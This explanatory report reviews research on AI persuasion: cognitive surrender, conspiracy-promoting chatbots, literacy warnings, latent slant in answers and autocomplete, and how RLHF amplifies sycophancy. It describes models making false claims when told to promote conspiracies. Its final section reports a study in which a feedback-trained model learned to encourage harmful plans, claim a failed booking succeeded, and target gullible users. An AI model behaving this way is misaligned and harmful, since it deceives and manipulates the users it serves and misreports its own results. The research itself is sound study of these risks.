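The results from the chatbots without facts don't establish whether people weighed the arguments or only counted them, because either would have produced the same response. How long the persuasion lasted is a better check. The AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' effect, so AI persuasion seems no shallower than persuasion by a person typing. Both could still be fairly shallow, since most of each effect was gone within months and people may not think very hard about a stranger's messages on transport policy.

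### Do people stop checking?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest. They tested for it with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

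In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and 238 had GPT-4o available beside each puzzle but were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
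| Chatbot available, with a wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants with a chatbot were also more confident than those without one (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% makes people look more gullible than they were. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many people would have reached the tempting answer by themselves, and anyone who did so counts as having followed the advice. It is more useful to ask how many right answers the chatbot spoiled. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points when the chatbot was wrong, and participants consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by

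14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

So when people asked the chatbot and it was wrong, it turned a right answer into a wrong one roughly a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because people may be more likely to ask about puzzles they can't solve.

Whether this counts as surrender depends on why people did it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible, and someone who has found chatbots reliable has little reason to rework a puzzle for no reward. Their third experiment, with 450 people online, gave about half of the participants a reason by offering them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and telling them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback.

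However, the rewarded group also did much better on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, with 64.2% correct compared with 42.4% in the other group. When the chatbot was wrong, 45.5% of the rewarded group's answers were right, 18.7 points below its unaided score, while the other group scored 11.7 points below its own. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general without making them especially wary of the chatbot, even though anyone who copied its mistakes could see from the feedback that it had been wrong.

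In an experiment with 485 people, those given 30 seconds per puzzle consulted a chatbot slightly less often than those with no time limit (49.9% against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often. The two-route model might lead one to expect more reliance on the chatbot under time pressure, but consulting it used up some of the 30 seconds, which may have put people off.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people will still admit that they don't know, which Shaw and Nave had not measured. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used got nearly all of them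 wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results, and people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

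Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, since participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers also tried the questions on three newer models, which all got the hardest question wrong but often got the others right. Participants who expected a chatbot to know about films were following a reasonable rule, but the study was designed to make that rule fail.

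In the groups with money at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer if they were more than 50% sure. People with AI put their confidence at 73.5 on average. Answering made sense given that confidence, and their mistake was being far too confident. In that experiment, people with AI got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%, for an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents.

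Money made people a bit more careful. When the researchers displayed the payment rule beside every question, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Some probably had doubts they hadn't bothered to act on when nothing depended on the answer. People with money at stake also declined to answer more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% among people with the same stakes but no AI.

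People usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, so the weight they gave the AI's advice is striking. Marcoccia and colleagues can't say why. People might trust AI, find it easier to commit to an answer already in front of them, or mistake an easily read answer for knowledge. They do seem to respond to signs that an answer needs checking. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which users were more likely to verify an answer if the AI's response expressed uncertainty.

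Outside the laboratory, the evidence is indirect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3.2 million interactions with a mathematics learning platform over ten years. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The time high school students spent fell by 31.3%, and the time ten- and eleven-year-olds spent did not detectably change. Response times in supervised tests showed no such gap. On supervised questions that checked what students remembered, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 44%.

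Rismanchian and colleagues call this a sign of cognitive surrender across a whole population. They inferred AI use from the timing rather than observing it, although the supervised tests make other explanations hard to believe. Still, a student who copies an answer to finish homework doesn't necessarily believe it. The study gives good reason to think that many students skip the work when they can, but we can learn little from it about what they believe.

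### Can people tell true claims from false ones?

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest to testing this. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of claims in the chatbot's case for the theory that a second AI model with web access rated false.

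| Chatbot | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

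How often a model made false claims had little effect on how much it changed people's beliefs. Grok 4 made false claims about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and raised belief nearly as much. Gemini 3 Pro was the least accurate of the three newer models and the least persuasive when arguing for a theory, which could mean some people noticed the errors. But the models differ in many other ways, and their intervals overlap.

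People's opinions of the chatbots are harder to explain away. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, it made false claims about five times as often as when it argued against one (22.8% against 4.5%). Yet participants rated its arguments for the theory as stronger, found it less adversarial and said that it had told them more that was new. They thought it no more biased. In the experiment without safeguards, people's general trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory to them, and by 0.37 after one had argued against it. (One sentence in the paper, about the four experiments combined, gives the higher ratings to the chatbot that argued against the theory. It contradicts the abstract and is probably a slip.)

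Some of this has an innocent explanation. Participants had picked theories that they half believed, so a chatbot promoting the theory was partly agreeing with them, and made-up evidence is bound to be new to people. But neither point explains the bias ratings, because people who could sense that a chatbot was making things up should have rated it as more biased than one that mostly told the truth.

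Participants had little time to check whether the claims were true. Conversations in the first experiment had a median length of about five minutes and contained roughly 13 concrete, checkable claims relevant to the theory, or one every 24 seconds, while the participant was also reading and typing replies. Knowing the subject probably helps a little. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

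There is one hint that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who talked to a chatbot arguing against their theory moved at least 40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7% of those who talked to one arguing for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that true arguments may be better at producing large changes of mind. But some of the difference may come from the scale, because average belief started at 55, which left a typical person 55 points of room to fall and only 45 to rise.

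Corrections like the one in the chemtrails case lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, again to below the starting level. So people can change their minds back when someone tells them what was wrong. It is less clear whether they were using their judgement, because the correction also came from a confident chatbot. A person who simply believed whichever chatbot had spoken last would show much the same pattern.

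Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments gave truth an advantage, because it made the model less persuasive when arguing for the theories but left it about as persuasive when arguing against them. Even in the conversations where GPT-4o followed the instruction to argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

GPT-5.2 didn't need that instruction. It mostly argued against the theories even when researchers told it to promote them. It refused outright in 15.6% of conversations, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. In both cases, limits on what the model would or could say protected readers, so the results aren't evidence that readers had become better at spotting falsehoods.

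People were more careful about what they would repeat in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After a chatbot argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and about 4 with Gemini 3 Pro, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

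This may mean that people kept some doubts about what the chatbot had told them. Costello and colleagues think people may be more cautious about sharing things that could turn out to be false, because it can damage their reputation. That seems plausible, but this caution needn't involve any judgement of the particular claims. Someone may be convinced that the moon landing was a hoax and still not want their colleagues to know. The difference in sharing was also as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards what the chatbot argued, so it doesn't seem to depend on whether the arguments had persuaded them.

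### What labels and warnings reveal

Telling people that an AI wrote an argument doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, Americans read arguments about public policy that a language model had written. The researchers told some of them that the author was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much the text persuaded them. People seem to have responded to the arguments themselves, which is some evidence against the idea that they were relying on the author's authority, or were persuaded because they forgot or didn't know that a machine wrote the text.

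A warning about motives has a much larger effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short notice saying that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. A chatbot then tried to change participants' views. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, using either facts or emotional appeals, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second.

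Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In absolute terms, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots moved people who weren't warned by only about 8 points. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and in the second experiment the result for the general warning alone was borderline (p = 0.053).

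So a warning of a few sentences can make people harder to persuade, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that fluent text gets past their judgement whatever they do. But the warning may have made them more sceptical of everything without improving their judgement. Suppose an honest chatbot moves people 10 points towards a true conclusion and a dishonest one moves them 10 points towards a false conclusion. General scepticism would cut both effects to around 5 points, whereas better judgement would reduce the dishonest chatbot's effect and leave the honest one's mostly unchanged. Orchinik and Rand had no honest chatbot for comparison, because all of theirs were instructed to persuade, and they say that future research needs to settle this.

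Their evidence against a general loss of trust is that the warning lowered people's trust in AI by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be chance. But people can go on trusting AI in general while discounting everything that one particular chatbot tells them, good arguments included. Other details also fit a simple discount. The reduction didn't differ detectably between factual and emotional appeals or from one political question to another. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, and this added nothing, although knowing the side in advance would have let them prepare counterarguments. (They would have found out from the chatbot's first message anyway.)

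Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further, whether towards a conspiracy theory or away from it. If warnings work by lowering trust, even for a single conversation, they will probably also make it harder for a chatbot to talk someone out of a false belief.

Warnings have limits too. Participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Orchinik and Rand also tested their warning only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Someone who knows they are hearing one side of a housing debate can recall some of the other side, but few people could recall anything to counter a made-up government document.

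### How the three claims stand

Ease of reading is the weakest of the three. People use it as a clue when they are guessing whether a claim is true. But chatbots lose a good deal of their influence when they write just as smoothly with less substance. Fluency may add some influence, though nobody can say how much until someone tests the same claims in good and bad prose.

The claim that people stop checking is largely right for puzzles and trivia, where one short answer settles the question. Calling it surrender goes too far, because people checked more when they had money at stake, and relying on a source that is usually right is sensible. The experiments had the AI give wrong answers about half the time or nearly always, so they can't show how often not checking misleads people in ordinary use. For political arguments, the effect of the warning suggests people could scrutinise a chatbot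 more than they normally do.

The third claim has the best support. People who talked to a chatbot that made many false claims thought it had argued well and was no more biased than an honest one. Thinking harder would probably help them only a little, because they can't tell which claims are false without checking sources outside the conversation.

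## How ordinary answers and writing suggestions carry a slant

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody had told the chatbot to persuade. People who ask a chatbot about a strike or a tariff usually just want information, and usually nobody has told the chatbot to take a side. Its answer can still favor one side, even if every sentence in it is true. A latent slant is a lean in a model's ordinary answers that nobody asked for in the prompt.

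### Where a lean comes from

A model learns from its training text which words tend to follow which, so it reproduces accounts of an event that are common in that text more readily than rare ones. According to *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, this spreads majority accounts of history at the expense of minority ones, without anybody intending it. The training text also over-represents some languages and places. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites small audits in which the values in models like GPT-3 were closer to dominant American values than to those of other cultures.

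Post-training can add a lean of its own, because the reward model learns whatever the raters happened to prefer. Suppose a model can write two equally accurate accounts of a strike, one of them warmer towards the strikers, and raters prefer the warmer one 55 times in 100. A standard method turns that preference into a difference in score of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. At its optimum, training then multiplies the odds of the warmer account by

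e^(0.20/β),

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, so a model that used to write the two accounts equally often now writes the warmer one 88% of the time. These figures are invented and real training is messier, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. The raters needn't have been thinking about politics at all.

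Developers also train models to avoid hateful or toxic language. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* warns that this can stop a model from engaging with sensitive subjects, especially ones that concern marginalised groups. The model's answers may then leave out the history of the people this training was meant to protect.

### Two accurate summaries of one strike

A 60-word description of an event leaves out nearly everything about it. The two summaries of the Seattle General Strike below are illustrations, not chatbot output, and every sentence in them is accurate.

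> Summary A: In February 1919, 65,000 workers in Seattle stopped work to back shipyard workers who wanted better pay. Strikers set up milk stations for families and kitchens that served thousands of meals a day. The mayor brought in hundreds of extra police, but the strike stayed peaceful. It ended after five days.

> Summary B: In February 1919, a general strike halted much of Seattle for five days. The 65,000 people who stopped work included many with no pay dispute of their own. Streetcars stopped running, and a committee of strikers decided which services could continue. The shipyard workers got no pay rise.

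Both summaries are accurate, and they agree on the date, the number of strikers and the strike's length. But readers of Summary A learn about milk and meals, while readers of Summary B learn about streetcars and the strike's failure. If someone then asks whether strikes are a fair way to settle a dispute, the two groups will have different facts in mind. GPT-4o selected facts in this way when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. A model without such an instruction still has to select facts, and it does so according to tendencies it learned in training.

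A lean is hard to spot in a single answer. If a model wrote four-fact summaries of a strike, and each fact had a 60% chance of favouring the strikers, 48% of its summaries would contain three or four favourable facts. For an even-handed model, with a 50% chance for each fact, the figure would be 31%. Someone who reads one such summary can't tell which model wrote it, so researchers have to compare many answers, or many readers.

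### What an uninstructed lean does to people

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of two events, either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. The events were the Seattle strike and a series of student protests in 1968, in which a group called the Third World Liberation Front campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. For the default AI summaries, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For two other versions, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

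Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored each opinion from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

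(The 0.21 differs from the gap between the averages because of rounding.)

The default summaries moved opinion by 0.10 points (0.14 standard deviations), about half the effect of deliberately liberal framing. On a 0–100 scale, that would be 2.5 points, much less than the 8 to 12 points that chatbots often produce when used to persuade.

The evidence for this small effect is also fairly weak. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each. An overall effect would have to appear in at least one group, so either the effect is real and the study was barely large enough to detect it, or the overall result was due to chance.

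Wikipedia is an imperfect comparison, too. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people scored higher on knowledge tests after reading AI summaries than after reading Wikipedia articles. If readers took in more of a story about workers who wanted better pay, they might have become more sympathetic to strikes even if the text had no slant. This can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o also wrote the conservative summaries, and those moved opinion the other way. But it could account for some of the 0.10-point shift.

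The evidence for a slant in the text itself looks stronger. GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. Shu and colleagues don't identify which stage of training caused this.

A slanted model has more chances to influence someone in a conversation than in a summary. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (had not gone far enough) to 10 (had gone too far). Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers gave the model no stance in some conversations. In others, they told it to maintain, if tenable, either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far. They never told it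 to persuade anyone.

Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was given that stance, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was given the opposite one. When it was given no stance, they moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". On a 0–100 scale, these shifts would be 9.6, 3.8 and 3.7 points. The uninstructed model therefore moved opinion about as far as the model with the "too far" stance, but in the opposite direction.

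GPT-4o also argued the two sides differently. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the reasons given by 83% of the people who disagreed. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by only 25% of those who disagreed, and it hedged and changed the subject more often. It flattered people in nearly every conversation. The flattery made them feel that it agreed with them, but had no detectable link to how much their opinions changed.

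Frantzi and colleagues suspect that training made GPT-4o better at arguing for positions it already leaned towards, whatever their merits, but they concede that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may simply be scarcer. The control group recorded a short statement, which takes less thought than discussing feminism for ten minutes, so some of the 3.7-point shift may come from thinking about the subject for longer. The study covers only one topic and one model, since retired, and the researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

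### How much persuading everyday answers do

In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra looked for persuasion in conversations that don't call for it. They turned each of 40 posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into a question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered simulated users who wrote in 15 different styles, from argumentative to emotional. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, checked each reply against a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

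When models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies to Reddit posts contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, and an assistant should usually give reasons for its advice. Encouragement also counts as a technique, and it appeared in 53.1% of the replies about mental health. Longer replies also have more room for at least one technique. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques but didn't measure anybody's beliefs, so they can't tell whether the replies would have persuaded real users.

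Framing, or presenting information in a way that favours a certain view, matters more for slant. It appeared in 34.3% of the models' replies and in about 5% of the human ones. When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, and prompts for the user to reflect nearly disappeared. Everyday answers therefore differ from deliberate persuasion, although they share some of its methods. Replies also varied much more between models than with the user's style, which suggests that much depends on how each developer trained its model.

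### Answers that lean towards the user's party

A model can also lean differently for different people. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a user's earlier conversations when answering a new question. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested whether this changes political answers.

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions through the participant's own account, such as where the Senate candidates stood on corruption, or whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could measure how much the answers varied when the memory setting stayed the same. Two AI models from different companies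 then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being given information about which answers had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The answer with memory was at least one point more favourable to the user's party than the answer without memory in 19% of comparisons, and at least one point less favourable in 14%. The average shift therefore comes from a small imbalance between many random changes in both directions. Answers to Democrats moved by 0.11 standard deviations and answers to Republicans by 0.08, but the Republican shift was not statistically clear by itself.

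The AI judges found that ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Turning memory on didn't change the political leaning of the cited websites or the tone towards each candidate, so the researchers think the difference lies in what the answers emphasised. For example, ChatGPT named the Republican candidate first in 56% of its answers to Democrats with memory off and 48% with memory on.

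The AI judges may be slanted, but each judge rated all four answers to a question together, so a constant slant should mostly cancel out. A bigger limitation is that the audit measured only answers, so it provides no evidence that anyone's opinion changed. The analysis is also preliminary, and Princeton CITP says the numbers may change.

The audit can't distinguish between at least two possible causes. The model may have learned from users' approval to tell people what they like to hear. Or it may emphasise subjects the user has asked about before, and those subjects may happen to favour one party. In the second case, a teacher who often asks about school budgets might get more about education policy, which could be exactly what they want from a voting guide.

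### When the suggestion becomes the user's own text

A writing assistant can slant what people write under their own names. When a user pauses while writing an email or a post, the assistant suggests a continuation, which the user can accept by pressing a key. The accepted words become part of the user's own argument, and the user may come to believe them. Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion" in 2023 and ran the experiment that started this line of research.

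Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

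Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted survey opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19.

Paid participants might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the assistant did influence the posts of fast writers more. But it also influenced people who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, and even among those whose views differed, the figure was 30%.

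Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found a larger effect. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. That would be about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, as much as many chatbots shift people's views when they argue openly.

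Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before they started writing, and their opinions moved less. The information alone therefore can't explain the shift, and something about seeing the arguments while writing seems to matter. People don't have to accept the suggestions to be influenced by them. About 30% of participants with the assistant accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Because these people chose to ignore the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the 30% probably began further from the AI's position, which makes their shift towards it harder to dismiss.

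Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism, and she listed three candidates:

- People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable.
- People may infer what they think from what they find themselves writing.
- The suggested arguments may simply come to mind more easily when people are asked for their opinion.

The last explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, since it doesn't require them to have written anything they disagreed with. But someone who ignores a suggestion's exact words may still write about its idea, so the other two explanations remain possible.

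The second experiment had 1,097 participants and measured changes in opinion better, because the researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group did not.

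Some participants were warned about the bias before they wrote, and others were told about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. By contrast, the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of chatbots that argued about politics. Perhaps people can guard against an argument they recognize as one, but not against a suggestion that appears while they are thinking about how to finish a sentence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the autocomplete warning to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, which people may have learned to ignore. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to the biased suggestion.

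In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately built in a strong bias. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested took the intended side. A commercial assistant that nobody has told to take a side may be much less biased, and these results can't show how biased it is or whether a weaker bias would have a noticeable effect.

### Is a slant manipulation?

No summary is neutral, and teachers and newspapers also choose what to emphasise, so a slant in an AI's answer may not be a fault in itself. Slant is also hard to measure, because the sources used for comparison have their own. Dolan (2026), in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*, reports on a study that found different political leanings in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI produces with AI. Researchers can measure the distance between the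 two, but they have no neutral encyclopedia to compare them with. The midpoint between two sides isn't always the fairest position either. GPT-4o's accounts of anti-Black race riots leaned liberal, but an account halfway between the rioters' view and their victims' would not be fairer.

Slanted output is not necessarily manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which also requires that the output be likely to make people's decisions worse. Nothing in the history study suggests that reading the default summaries made people any worse at judging strikes.

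The reply works less well for the biased writing assistants. A person who knows a newspaper's politics can allow for them or buy a different paper. About three-quarters of the people who used the assistants in the 2026 experiments called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. Telling people about the bias didn't help them resist it. That comes close to manipulation as hidden influence. However, the researchers had planted the bias deliberately. If an unintended bias affected people in the same way, philosophers who think manipulation requires intent would not call it manipulation, while those who consider only the effect on a person's judgement probably would.

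For ordinary answers, it may be more useful to ask whether the missing facts would have changed the person's mind. Summary A leaves out that the shipyard workers got no pay rise. That fact matters little to someone mildly curious about 1919, but it may be the most important one about the event for a union member deciding whether to vote for a sympathy strike. The model often has no information about which of these people is asking. Memory could help provide it, but in the Princeton audit, memory also moved answers towards the party the user already supported.

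## How training on approval teaches flattery and manipulation

The Princeton result may have arisen because ChatGPT learned from users' approval to tell people what they like to hear. Developers do train models on approval, and the mathematics of the usual method explains how raters' slight preference for answers that agree with them can produce a model that agrees nearly all the time.

### From a comparison to a habit

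Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the gap between two scores stands for how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

People choose each answer half the time when the scores are equal, and they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1.

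The developer then adjusts the language model, π, to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. In the second, π₀ is the model before this step, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily this change is penalised. The reward model only imitates human judgement, so without the penalty, a model trained to raise its score can end up writing strange text that people would dislike.

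The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

So training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), the multiplier used in the strike example. Now suppose a user states a false belief that the old model agrees with 20% of the time and corrects 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 52 times in 100, so its score is higher by ln(52/48), or 0.08.

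| β (invented figures) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 54.7 | 93% |

The raters preferred the correction in 48 of every 100 comparisons. A model that copied their preferences would agree with the user about half the time. But this training rewards the highest average score, so if the penalty is weak enough, even a slight preference for agreement makes the model agree almost every time.

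The habit can also spread to subjects that nobody rated. If raters choose agreeable answers slightly more often on diets, football and taxes, the reward model can use agreement to predict their choices, and it will probably do so on vaccines too. Raters do seem to prefer agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. It argues that more comparisons can't solve the problem, because a choice between two answers can't fully express what the annotator values.

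That may be true of comparisons alone, but developers can change the rest of the method. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a form of training that prevents any increase in agreement and otherwise stays as close as possible to the ordinary result. It also describes the earlier evidence that human feedback strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational. Finding that a model is more sycophantic after training doesn't establish whether the reward model, the algorithm or the two together caused the increase.

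### Learning whom to manipulate

Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of how badly this could go. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

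| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| User wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to question whether the trip was wise |
| User is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
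| User asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved acceptably except in some of its advice to unsure users, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family showed the same pattern.

In those runs, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for the conversations about harmful plans, since many real people would rather hear a hard truth. So they ran those conversations again with a mixture of users, each with a short description that the model could read. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded encouragement. When these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else proper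 advice. The model also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't reveal that they were gullible.

Training can teach a model to manipulate 2% of users even when the other 98% would disapprove, because the formula above applies to each prompt separately and the description is part of the prompt. The disapproval of the 98% would outweigh the approval of the 2% only if the model couldn't tell the two groups apart. Personalisation, which many users want, therefore also makes targeted manipulation possible.

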